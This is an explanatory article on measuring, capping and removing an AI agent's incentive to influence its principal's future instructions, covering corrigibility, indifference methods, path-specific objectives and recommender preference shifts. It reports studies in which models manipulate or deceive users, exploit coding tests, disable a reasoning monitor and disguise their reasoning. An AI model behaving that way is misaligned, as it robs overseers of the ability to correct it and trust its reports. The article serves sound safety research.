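# Measuring and capping an AI agent's influence on its own future instructions

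## Why an agent's influence on its instructions might be measured and capped

An AI agent's principal is the person or body whose instructions it should follow. What the principal asks for next depends on their beliefs, values and circumstances. The agent can affect all of these by writing progress reports, answering questions, recommending options and changing the situation the principal later faces. It can therefore obey every instruction and still greatly influence what those instructions are. Researchers in AI safety have proposed two kinds of remedy. The first is to remove the agent's reason to exert such influence, or to forbid it. The second is to measure the influence and allow it only up to a limit, which requires a way to quantify it.

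### Obeying instructions and shaping them

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) uses the definition that Nate Soares and colleagues gave in 2015. A corrigible agent at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off, does not try to manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair or report broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it. An agent that follows instructions meets much of this definition, since it will stop when its principal tells it to. But Carey and Everitt's short summary of corrigibility also requires that the agent not inappropriately influence the instructions it follows.

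Their running example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping a person talking. When the user asks it to shut down, it might open a new chat window and carry on. It might also shape the conversation so that the user never asks. A test of obedience catches only the new window. Carey and Everitt define obedience as

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,

where H = 0 is the human's request to shut down, S = 0 is the shutdown, and do(·) means that someone imposes the request from outside, whatever led up to it. An agent can satisfy this formula perfectly while making sure that the request almost never comes. They therefore add two conditions. The agent must ensure that the human is vigilant, which means that the human requests shutdown whenever carrying on has a lower expected value than stopping. It must also be cautious, so that shutting it down does no expected harm. Even then a gap remains,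 as they point out: an agent that meets all three conditions could cure cancer and at the same time manipulate people into giving it more computing power.

Ordinary planning gives an agent a reason to influence its principal, even if it has no ill will towards anyone. Yudkowsky, in *User manipulation*, argues that an agent aligned well enough to take instructions from its users will, unless something averts it, forecast greater success where those instructions are easier to carry out. An agent that ranks plans by expected success will rank some futures higher for that reason. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, derives a more general version. If people can override an agent's goal at any time, the goal's expected attainment is lower, so the agent has a reason to make an override less likely, whatever the goal is. It could do so by influencing its overseers, removing them, complying with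 them or becoming indispensable to them, and its choice depends on the downsides of each. A benevolent goal does not rule out influence. Harming humanity would defeat a goal of human welfare, but the people who hold the override are a small fraction of humanity, and managing them would set such a goal back very little.

Clark's argument applies only to agents that treat their goal as settled and see no corrective value in an override. If an agent is uncertain about its goal and faces a reasonably rational human, the incentive reverses, because the override gives the agent information it wants. Whether trained systems are more like the settled kind is a contested empirical question. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives one reason to worry about systems still in training: many partially learned goals give an AI an incentive to avoid further updates to those goals. An AI could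 easily avoid an update by not mentioning a fact that would prompt one.

The incentive also appears in systems far simpler than the agents Clark has in mind. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a content recommender that can improve its score either by predicting its users better or by changing who its users are so that they are easier to predict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy case in which a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first dose of conspiracy content at −100 but, once changed, rates each later dose at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of these ratings will convert him if it has more than two steps.

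That calculation assumes an ideal optimiser, but there is also experimental evidence. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the result shows what training can select for but gives little evidence of how often real people would be fooled.

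### Why the influence cannot be zero

A ban on all influence by an agent over its future instructions would also ban some truthful reports. Suppose an agent is partway through a job and has found a fault in the work, and the principal is about to say either "continue" or "stop". If the agent stays silent, the principal says "continue" with probability 0.6 and "stop" with probability 0.4. If the agent truthfully reports the fault, the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9.

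The report is useful because it changes the next instruction a great deal. An agent that kept the two pairs of figures equal would have to hide the fault, or report it too vaguely for the principal to act on. The principal's values need not change, since a principal who wants sound work would say "continue" when unaware of the fault and "stop" on learning of it. Sometimes values change too. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, observes that plain true facts can change what a person wants or is trying to do, and doubts that an AI could explain anything new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener ends up understanding it.

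An agent cannot avoid influencing people by choosing its facts carefully. Armstrong notes in *How much can value learning be disentangled* that helpful explainers and clever manipulators both simplify, leave things out and stress some points over others, and that one can manipulate people while telling them only the truth. Only inaction looks free of influence, and it is a poor policy. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change and found flaws in all of them. Some permitted influence that the person might not want, and others were so risk-averse that in many settings they counted only inaction as optimal.

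### Putting a number on influence

Measuring how much the fault report influenced the principal requires comparing what the principal says after it with what the principal would have said without it. If X is the agent's message and Y is the next instruction, P(Y | do(X = report)) is the distribution of instructions when someone makes the agent send the report. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) stress in *Quantifying causal influences* that this matches the ordinary conditional distribution P(Y | X = report) only if the message and the instruction have no common cause. If the agent mostly reports faults when a warning light is on, and the principal can also see the light, the records will show many stop instructions after reports, some of them caused by the light. Sending or withholding the report at random would separate the report's effect from the light's.

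An intervention of this kind yields a distribution over many occasions, while a counterfactual concerns a single occasion. If the principal heard the report and said "stop", the counterfactual is what the same principal would have said that day after silence. Carey and Everitt compute such quantities by holding every background factor at its actual value, changing one variable and recalculating the rest. The probability that the report turns a "continue" into a "stop" is then the total probability of the background conditions in which the principal says "continue" after silence and "stop" after the report. Repeated trials can estimate the two distributions but not this probability, because no trial can observe the same person on the same occasion both with and without the report. The figures in the example therefore give only a range. "Continue" falls from 0.6 to 0.1, so the report must flip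 at least 0.5 of all occasions in that direction. It cannot flip more than 0.6, because on the other occasions the principal would have said "stop" anyway.

Two measures of the distance between distributions recur in this literature. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|.

With P as the distribution of instructions after the report and Q as the distribution after silence, this gives ½(|0.1 − 0.6| + |0.9 − 0.4|) = 0.5. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no instruction could occur under both. It also equals the smallest possible share of occasions on which the report changes the instruction, which is why the lower limit above was 0.5. When there are only two possible instructions, the distance is the size of the average causal effect, which here is the increase of 0.9 − 0.4 in the chance of "stop"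 that reporting causes.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares ratios of probabilities instead of differences:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y) / Q(y)].

*Effects of Distributional Biases on Gradient-Based Causal Discovery* (2025) applies the same formula to a variable's distributions before and after an intervention. Janzing and colleagues use it to define the strength of a causal link as the divergence between the original distribution and the one left when the link is cut. For the fault report, the divergence is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.6) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.4), or about 0.79 bits. Reversing the two distributions gives about 1.08 bits. If the principal would never have said "stop" after silence, any report that made "stop" possible would have an infinite score.

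The divergence suits a running budget because it adds up. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) uses this property to divide a change in a whole system among the separate mechanisms that produced it. Each contribution is zero or more, so a later one cannot cancel an earlier one. For an agent that sends many messages, the divergence for the whole exchange is the sum of the divergences at each step, provided that every step keeps the original point of comparison. An auditor can easily break this condition by comparing each step only with the state that the previous one left, which can understate the total. If the agent moves the principal from 0.6 to 0.1 in five equal steps, the five divergences measured this way sum to about 0.18 bits, against 0.79 for the same move in one step. Total variation does not shrink in this way, because the five steps of 0.1 still sum to 0.5.

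Both measures can also miss influence entirely if they average over too many circumstances. Janzing and colleagues give an example with three two-valued variables, in which X flips Y for every fixed value of a third variable Z but has no effect on the overall statistics of Y. Similarly, a message to the principal might turn every "continue" into "stop" on busy days and every "stop" into "continue" on quiet ones. If the two changes balance, the distance is zero even though the message reversed every instruction. Measuring busy and quiet days separately would detect this influence.

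### Cutting the influence, capping it or pricing it

The hard cut needs no such number. In one version, utility indifference, the designer gives the agent a compensating reward when the principal says "stop", so that the agent gains nothing by seeking or avoiding that instruction. In another, causal indifference, the agent plans for both instructions but disregards its own effect on which of them arrives. Designers can check that the incentive to influence the instruction is gone by using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of an agent's decisions, their effects and its goals. In the example, if finishing the job is worth 10 to the agent and "stop" now brings a compensating 10, the agent has no reason to hide the fault or to mention it, and it will stay silent if writing the report takes any effort. Carey and Everitt say the shortcoming of causal indifference is that it does not give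 the agent an incentive to inform the human properly.

A graded budget accepts that the agent will influence the principal and limits by how much. Let I(π) be the measured influence of a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and let R be the reward for the task. A cap and a penalty are then different problems:

Cap: maximise E[R] subject to I(π) ≤ B.

Penalty: maximise E[R] − λ × I(π).

The cap sets a maximum level of influence, B, while the penalty sets only a weight, λ, so the level depends on the agent's trade-off. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that penalties are usually the wrong tool for non-negotiable requirements. They discuss deep learning in general, with examples such as sparsity and fairness, but their argument applies to influence with very little change.

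A fixed penalty on influence fails when the agent has the most to gain from steering its principal. Suppose "continue" is worth 10 to the agent and "stop" is worth 0, and the agent can choose wording that raises the probability of "continue" from 0.6 by any amount x up to 0.4. Its influence in total variation is x, so with a penalty of λ per unit of influence, its objective is 6 + (10 − λ)x. The agent raises the probability to 1 if λ = 8 and leaves it at 0.6 if λ = 12. At λ = 10 it is indifferent, so no penalty reliably produces a shift of 0.1, whereas a cap of B = 0.1 does. If "continue" is instead worth 20, the agent raises the probability to 1 even at λ = 12, but the cap still holds the shift to 0.1.

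Ramirez and colleagues prove a sharper result for a problem with a curved trade-off, in which the goal is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some level between 0 and 1. Any coefficient below 1 yields a solution that ignores the limit, any coefficient above 1 drives sin x to zero and leaves cos x at its maximum, and no coefficient recovers the right answer. Even when a workable coefficient exists, finding it can be slow. In one of their examples, it took seven full training runs to find a coefficient that made a network at least 50% sparse. They also argue that a stated level helps accountability, because anyone can check it and see when someone relaxes it, while a lower coefficient can pass for routine tuning.

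They do not claim that caps are always better. A penalty may be the more natural choice for a soft preference that is one aim among several, and in convex problems the right penalty coefficient gives the same answer as the cap. A system that stays within a cap on its training data may also exceed it on new data. This last caveat is especially important here because designers know least about how a principal will react outside training.

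A cap also has every flaw of the measure it uses. If influence is measured by total variation from a baseline of silence, a cap of B = 0.3 forbids the true fault report, which scores 0.5, and treats an agent that hides the fault as fully compliant. Raising B to 0.5 allows the report, but it also allows a flattering message that makes "continue" certain, because that message scores only 0.4.

Any proposal to limit an agent's influence on its instructions has to answer four questions. The first is what to measure, which could be the principal's next instruction, the principal's beliefs and values, or some proxy for these. The second is which baseline to compare against, since the agent staying silent is only one option. The third is how large the measurement error is, since no one can observe the same principal on the same occasion both with and without the agent's message. The fourth is what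 kind of influence the limit allows.

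## Path-specific objectives: removing the incentive while influence remains

Before making a hard cut, a designer must know which variables the agent could benefit from changing. A causal influence diagram shows them.

### Finding the incentive on a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph whose arrows never form a loop. Its nodes stand for the agent's decisions, the utilities it maximises, and everything else that matters in the situation. An arrow from A to B means A directly affects B, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw one for a content recommender in *Agent Incentives*. The choice of posts affects the user's opinions, both of these affect clicks, and clicks are the utility.

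An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its effect on X makes a difference to its utility. Let o be what the agent observes, d an alternative decision, and X_d the value that X would have taken under d. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o],

where U(X_d) is the utility with X changed to X_d and the agent's actual decision left in place everywhere else. In the earlier example, where only "continue" is worth anything to the agent, its best choice is the flattering message, which makes that instruction certain and earns 10. Now replace only the instruction with the one the principal would have given after the true report of the fault. The chance of "continue" drops to 0.1 and expected utility to 1, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the instruction.

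The diagram is enough to find the danger without these numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows the incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. No choice of numbers can create the incentive without such a path, and when there is one, some choice of numbers does, though not necessarily those of the case at hand. The path must start at the decision because an agent cannot use a variable it cannot influence. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would always gain from its opponent resigning immediately but may have no way to make that happen. An older definition counted this as an incentive, but the paper's definition does not.

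Because the test uses only the arrows, a designer can apply it before measuring anything, but it can only show whether an incentive exists. Everitt and colleagues say their results do not help compare the strength of different incentives. They also say the definition leaves out side effects. If a variable has no route to utility, there is no instrumental control incentive on it, even if every optimal policy pushes it the same way.

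In their repair for the recommender, the designer rewards the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, instead of for real clicks. This cuts the path from the user's changed opinions to the utility. The arrow from posts to opinions remains, because a real person still sees the posts.

### Indifference to the instruction

Utility indifference and causal indifference, the two hard cuts described earlier, apply the same idea to a shutdown request. Carey and Everitt write both as algorithms, which makes it easier to see how they differ. Let H = 1 mean "carry on" and H = 0 mean "shut down", with a reward N for the normal task and a reward S for shutting down properly. Under utility indifference, the compensating reward leads the agent to choose its early actions to maximise E[N | H = 1], so it plans as though no shutdown request will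 ever come. It therefore has no reason to prepare for one, and it may build subagents that nobody can switch off.

Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised causal indifference from an idea of Chris Olah's. In Carey and Everitt's version, the agent maximises

E[N | do(H = 1)] + E[S | do(H = 0)].

Each term fixes the instruction regardless of what the agent does, so in the agent's calculation no action makes either instruction more likely. The agent still prepares for both, because a policy that leaves it unable to shut down scores badly on the term for H = 0. Commenters on Taylor's post pointed out that this design also makes the agent ignore advance evidence of the instruction. If a coin flip decides whether someone presses the shutdown button, the agent ignores the coin as well as the button. The commenters wanted an agent that would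 react to early signs of a shutdown and limit the damage, without trying to affect the button.

Both algorithms also depend on the assumption that an agent indifferent to the instruction will leave the human able to judge when to give it. Carey and Everitt construct a case where this assumption fails. A human wants shutdown half the time and, if not manipulated, requests it exactly when they want it. The agent can manipulate the human, who may then fail to request shutdown, and manipulation earns the agent a small reward unrelated to the instruction. Either kind of indifferent agent manipulates the human to collect this reward, then obeys whatever instruction it receives. The human's expected utility is −1/4, which is no better than shutting the agent down.

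Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes a physical version of the problem. An agent makes paperclips, and its owners can correct its reward function through an input terminal. Making paperclips earns the agent 10 in a time step. Typing in a bogus reward function earns nothing at first but 10^10000 in the following step, so an ordinary planner seizes the terminal. Holtman's agent plans in an imagined world where the present reward function scores all future steps, whatever anyone enters later. Entering the bogus function gains nothing in that world, so the agent makes paperclips. It has no incentive to control the terminal's signal, but it might still take the terminal apart for scrap metal. Holtman's remedy is to put the terminal far from the factory and keep a supply of metal nearby that is easier to get. This leaves the diagram unchanged and requires the owners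 to foresee the side effect and make it not worthwhile for the agent.

### Scoring an action as if the principal had stayed on course

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn these proposals into a general method. They define delicate state as any part of the environment that is both subtle and manipulable. State is subtle when it is hard to specify a reward for it. People may not agree on how to rank its possible values, it may be wrong to build a ranking into a machine, or the law may forbid rewarding a particular outcome, as with the market price of an asset. State is manipulable when deliberate action can easily do harm. They suggest a person's political beliefs as an example, and a principal's beliefs and values fit the description equally well. Their method stops beliefs from serving as a means to reward, without specifying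 which beliefs are right.

For this to be safe, the delicate state must also be stable, meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling, or even being used as a mallet.

The method divides the state of the world into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part. The designer chooses a default action, ā, and works out how Z would evolve after it; call this Z_ā. Each candidate action a then receives the score

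U(a, Z_ā),

which is the return when the agent takes action a and the robust part of the world responds to it, but the delicate part develops as it would have after ā. This is the path-specific objective, so called because it counts only the effects of an action that travel along permitted paths in the diagram. Causal indifference is the special case where the forbidden path runs from the agent's early action to the instruction.

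In the fault-report example, a path-specific objective treats the instruction as the delicate state and silence as the default, so the agent scores every option with the chance of "continue" fixed at 0.6. Flattery, silence and the true report then all score 6, instead of 10, 6 and 1. The agent no longer has any reason to flatter or to hide the fault, but it has no reason to report it either. If the flattering message happens to be quicker to write, and the time saved is worth 0.1, flattery scores 6.1 and the agent sends it. The real chance of "continue" then rises from 0.6 to 1, just as it would if the agent had set out to flatter.

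Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to estimate Z_ā. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a policy the designer trusts. Failing that, the designer can write down a rule for how the state tends to drift, or assume it stays at its present value. The estimate must not depend on the agent's own action, since that would restore the incentive.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the result with an agent that has to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 and the short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short way, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. If the score treats the person as still on the path whatever happens, pushing gains the agent nothing and it goes the long way. Farquhar and colleagues then made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person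 in by accident. After such an accident, it deliberately took the short way. They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, since the agent adapts to the world as it finds it. The same flexibility is worrying in an agent that reports to a principal, because the agent would use a false belief it had planted by accident, even though it would not plant one for that purpose.

### The recommender experiment

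To test the method on something closer to a real incentive problem, Farquhar and colleagues used the content-recommendation simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. It has 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 environments. At each step the simulator draws ten users, loyal ones more often, and a small neural network picks an article type for each. Each click gives the network a reward of 1. Users who click become more loyal, and all users become slightly more interested in whatever the network showed them. The networks learn from each step, and every ten steps the simulator replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. This replacement can favour networks that have made their users more predictable.

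Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, because they thought a recommender may earn loyalty through good service but should not try to change preferences. They changed the score that decides which networks to copy, computing it as if preferences had followed a default course. One version kept preferences fixed at their starting values. Another let each user's favourite type of article grow slightly more popular at each step. A third simulated how preferences would have moved under a recommender that chose articles at random.

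Over 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds, all three versions reduced preference drift, measured as the cosine distance between starting and current preferences. The version based on the random recommender did slightly better than the other two. Recommendation accuracy barely fell, loyalty drifted as much as before, and the extra computation added less than 15% to training time.

Some drift remained because the simulated users come to like what they see, so even a recommender that picked articles at random changed their preferences. An accurate recommender changes them faster, since it shows each user the same topic more often. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, which moves recommenders between environments, slowed learning at first and so held drift down, but later it improved accuracy and ended with more drift. The result shows that removing the incentive removes only part of the influence,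 even when the method works as designed. It doesn't estimate how far real people's tastes would move, because the users' susceptibility is an assumption of the simulation. Farquhar and colleagues could not say how harmful the remaining drift was because, as they note, they did not know what desirable behaviour towards user preferences would be.

### Systematic influence without an incentive

*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) argues that this kind of drift can have a direction, which might make it harder to tolerate than aimless drift. Its example is a mobile game that matches each new player with an opponent and earns money when the player buys items. Players who lose tend to want the weapon the winner used. To remove the incentive to change how players rank the weapons, the designer requires the matching system to predict purchases as if each player's original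 ranking still held.

This works when the choice is between a plain longsword and a flashy, more expensive sword that is no better. Losing to an opponent with either sword teaches the player the same thing, that swords are useful, but losing to the flashy sword also raises its place in the player's ranking. If the system uses the original ranking instead, it predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword, so it gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy one.

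The cut can fail if the flashy sword is replaced with a flashy mace. Watching an expert with a mace raises the player's opinion of maces and also teaches the player how to use one. The system must now predict what a player with the new skill and the old ranking would buy, but it has never seen such a player, because skill and ranking always change together in its data. Two predictors fit that data equally well. One predicts purchases from the ranking, so restoring the old ranking removes the advantage of the mace. The other predicts purchases from the skill, so restoring the old ranking changes nothing and the system pushes maces as before. This ambiguity arises because skill and ranking have mutual information, meaning that knowing one tells you something about the other. Larger datasets may contain a few players with the rare combination, but these could be very unusual people. Armstrong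 and Gorman imagine an artist who never noticed how strong the mace was and bought it for its looks, in which case the system would base its treatment of everyone on that artist.

The same difficulty would arise with a principal. A detailed progress report gives the principal knowledge of the project and may also make them more attached to it. To score the report, the agent must predict what the principal would decide if they had the new knowledge but were no more attached than before. If the agent has learned to predict decisions from knowledge alone, it will favour reports that build attachment, even though the intended diagram contains no instrumental control incentive.

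In the discussion under the post, the researchers behind the incentive framework agreed that a variable without a control incentive can still be influenced, which is why they had added the word "instrumental" to the name. Armstrong and Gorman answered that the danger goes beyond side effects, since the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. As a possible fix, Holtman suggested also cutting the path through gameplay knowledge, and then through any other variable that carries the same information. Each further cut also reduces the system's ability to do its job. Holtman also doubted that designers could easily get a clean model of users' original opinions. Training it on only one post per user would work, but it would leave so little data that recommendations might become much worse.

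Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge Armstrong and Gorman's problem and give their own example, in which the content that most interests a user, given the user's present views, would also radicalise them. They add that experiments cannot in general identify path-specific effects beyond a single time step. Suppose an agent's first action changes the state of a project, and that state affects both the agent's reward and what the principal believes. The score combines the reward from the project as it actually went with the beliefs the principal would have formed had it gone the default way. No experiment can put one project into both states at once. A simulator can run both histories and combine them, and in some cases extra assumptions allow an estimate or a bound. With a real principal, the designer must rely on a model of that person.

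If the designer's forecast of the delicate state is wrong, the agent will misjudge some actions, but it still gains nothing by changing the delicate state, because the forecast stays the same whatever the agent does. This protection holds only if the agent's predictions use the forecast as intended, and the mace example shows how a learned predictor can get around it.

The safety of the whole method depends on stability. One bad outcome from ordinary behaviour is enough to show that a state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no way to prove that a state is stable. They describe stability as contingent, empirical and a matter of degree. They suggest that political preferences might be stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions. This reasoning applies less well to a principal who hears about a project mainly from one agent, since little else counteracts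 that agent's accidental effects.

### Accepting updates as if refusing them

Hudson proposes a newer way to remove this incentive, the corrigibility transformation, which converts an agent's goal into one that gives it no reason to resist changes to the goal. In Hudson's example, an agent in a grid must cross a tile to reach its target. The tile may trigger a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. Going straight to the target is worth 10 if the agent refuses any request and 5 if it accepts, while a detour to press the button first is worth 9. The agent will therefore go straight to the target and refuse any request. If it is forbidden to refuse, it will take the detour. If it is offered a large enough reward for shutting down, it will try to trigger the request.

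The transformation begins by letting the agent refuse updates at no cost, which makes the detour pointless. It then pays the agent for each action at the moment of choice, and the payment is the long-run value that the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused all updates. Accepting updates earns a small bonus, δ, on top:

reward = Q(action, refusing) + δ if the agent accepts.

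Going straight to the target and accepting any shutdown request now earns 10 + δ, compared with 9 + δ for the detour and 10 for refusing. The agent therefore goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked. Since its objective counts only the immediate reward, it gains nothing by surviving to pursue the goal later.

Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible for any original goal that does not value the agent having a particular goal for its own sake. The proof requires that refusing an update carry no penalty and that other ways of blocking one carry at least a small penalty. Hudson also proves that the agent performs as well as before until an update arrives, provided that an action's consequences do not depend on which goal the agent holds.

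In the first of two grid experiments, agents trained on the transformed goal showed the intended behaviour at a high rate. Agents almost never did so if they were trained in the standard way, given extra reward for updates, or forced to accept them. Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73.4% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, they disabled it 1.0% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. They exploited the tests about as often as before, which is expected because the transformation does not change the underlying goal. Hudson only described the new goal in a prompt, so the results are weak evidence of what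 training on it would produce.

The transformation covers only updates that arrive through channels the designer has designated, not everything a principal might say. The reward still includes the full long-run value of each action under the original goal. If an optimistic report would lead the principal to grant more computing power, and that would help with the task, the agent still has a reason to write the report. Path-specific objectives would remove this reason, provided the designer had marked the principal's beliefs as delicate. Hudson accepts that, even for the designated channels, an AI may prevent a shutdown as an unintended side effect, and suggests adding incentives for cautious action.

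### Measuring the influence that remains

Measuring influence would give a designer some evidence about stability. In the recommender simulation, neither a random recommender nor an accurate one trained on a path-specific objective has an incentive to change preferences, so the diagram does not distinguish them. Only the measured drift shows that the accurate one changes users more. A designer could similarly compare the instructions that follow an agent's messages with those that follow the default, and look for a difference that the incentive analysis cannot detect. The quickly written flattery would show up as a shift of 0.4, and a cap of 0.1 would block it even though the agent did not intend to influence its instructions.

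The hard cut has a different advantage: it changes what the agent looks for. An agent that gains from "continue" and operates under a cap has an incentive to use its whole allowance in that direction, and to find influence that the measure misses, such as opposite effects on busy and quiet days that cancel in the average. If the cut works, the agent gains nothing by either, and the measure only needs to detect accidental influence. That is far easier than detecting the influence of an agent that benefits from the measure's errors. Where a learned predictor has let the incentive back in, as with the mace, detection becomes harder again.

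## Recommender systems: penalising shifts in what users prefer

A recommender's usual score counts clicks or viewing time and ignores changes in what the user likes. A system that completely overwrote someone's tastes would still score well as long as the person stayed engaged. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed penalising the system for such changes. The method forecasts how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before it is deployed, compares the forecast with changes that the designer trusts, and lowers the recommender's score according to the difference.

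### Forecasting preferences from clicks

At each step the recommender shows a slate, or list of items, and the user picks one. The vector u_t represents the user's preferences at step t, and the vector x_t represents the chosen item. Their dot product, x_t · u_t, is the item's value to the user, which Carroll and colleagues call engagement. Nobody can observe u_t, and the company has only its records of slates and choices.

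To get from choices to preferences, the method assumes a known choice model, a rule linking what people prefer to what they click. In this case the chance of picking an item rises exponentially with its value to the user. A neural network reads a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over that user's next preferences, which the choice model turns into a prediction of the next click:

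P(choice | history, slate) = Σ_u P(choice | u, slate) × P(u | history).

Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded clicks. The training data doesn't include users' preferences, but to predict clicks well over many histories, the network has to learn how those preferences change.

The program then forecasts the effect of a new recommender by simulating users' choices. The new recommender picks a slate, the network predicts the probability of each possible choice, and the program draws one choice from those probabilities, adds it to the history and repeats. The forecast is the average of many runs. The network has to make predictions from histories that no real user has produced, so the method works best if the company has already tried many different recommenders.

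The penalty also requires a harder estimate of what the same user would have preferred if a different recommender had served them from the start. One additional network infers the user's initial preferences from later clicks, and another uses those to predict the user's preferences under the alternative recommender. No record shows what the user would actually have preferred, and in tests these estimates were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary forecasts.

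*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) contrasts this approach with models of preference change borrowed from psychology and from opinion dynamics, the study of how people's views change as they interact. Learning the dynamics from data removes the need to choose such a model in advance. The approach still assumes a choice model, which could be wrong, and two different sets of preferences can predict exactly the same clicks. In the simulation, a moderately wrong choice model did little harm, and the network recovered preferences well despite the ambiguity.

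### Safe shifts and the price of leaving them

Carroll and colleagues don't define a bad change. They list a few "safe shifts", meaning courses of preference that they are willing to trust, and treat distance from these as a warning sign. For a recommender π, the distance is

D(u^π, u^safe) = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t^π − x_t · u_t^safe],

where x_t is the item the user picks under π, u_t^π is what the user prefers under π, and u_t^safe is what they would have preferred on the safe course. D is therefore the extra value that users now see in what they are watching, compared with the value they would have seen in the same items on the safe course.

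One safe course is for the user's preferences to stay as they were at the start. Its proposers call this very crude, since people also change their minds on their own. The other is the "natural" shift, which would ideally be how preferences develop in a user who could take in all the available content and had full control over how their tastes changed. No such user exists, so the method uses a user who receives random slates of recommendations instead.

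A random recommender has no aim, but it can still affect what users prefer because it shows them a small sample that reflects the catalogue. If nine in ten videos on a platform are about football, random recommendations may well turn users into football fans. Studies of how platforms amplify content have used other reference points, including a feed in reverse chronological order, a rival recommender and no platform at all. Each could give a different distance for the same system.

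With u_0 for the initial preferences and u^rnd for those under random slates, the penalised objective is

maximise Σ_t E[x_t · u_t^π] − ν₁ D(u^π, u_0) − ν₂ D(u^π, u^rnd).

Substituting the definition of D and rescaling gives

maximise Σ_t E[x_t · u_t^π + ν₁′ (x_t · u_0) + ν₂′ (x_t · u_t^rnd)].

The experiments gave these three terms equal weight, which is equivalent to subtracting a third of a unit of engagement for each unit of either distance. The second and third terms score items by preferences that the recommender cannot alter. They use the same two baselines, fixed preferences and random recommendations, as two of the path-specific scores that Farquhar and colleagues tested. The first term is ordinary engagement, which still rewards changing the user, so the other two terms have to outweigh that incentive.

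### What the penalty changed

The simulated users' preferences were directions on a circle, and nearly all started around 130°. Users chose less randomly when their preferences were near 80° and especially near 270°, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving them there. Users shifted towards tastes they expected future slates to satisfy, and they expected those slates to resemble the most common items in the current one. Carroll and colleagues adapted these dynamics from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

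They compared a policy trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole interaction with a myopic policy, which considers only the next choice. Under random slates, users stayed fairly spread out and drifted towards 80°. The reinforcement-learning policy drove them towards 270° instead and bunched them closely together. The myopic policy also pushed them towards 270°, but less strongly.

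The table gives totals over an interaction, averaged over 1,000 runs. Each of the two distances is engagement minus the value of the same items under the safe preferences.

| Policy | Engagement | Distance from initial preferences | Distance from natural shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 2.59 | 3.10 |
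| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

Without the penalty, the reinforcement-learning policy got the most engagement, but it did so by showing items that users would have given a slightly negative value at the start. The penalty removed most of this distance from users' initial preferences, along with 30% of the engagement. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though the penalised policy got less engagement than the unpenalised myopic one.

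The −0.93 is negative, unlike an ordinary distance, because D compares only the values of the items that users pick. Someone whose preferences move from 100° to 160° values an item at 130° as much as before, so D is zero for that item despite the 60° shift. D is negative if the user would have valued the items more under their original preferences than under their present ones. A low score therefore shows only that the user would have liked these items anyway, not that their preferences are unchanged.

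In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues explain why keeping the recommender myopic is an unreliable alternative to the penalty, even though the myopic policy produced less than half the distance. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and hurts the platform only later, when users stop trusting it, so a myopic system favours it. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A recommender can also look myopic when it isn't. If it picks each video by the predicted length of the whole session and the company keeps retraining it on its own results, it can converge on the policy that long-term reinforcement learning would have found.

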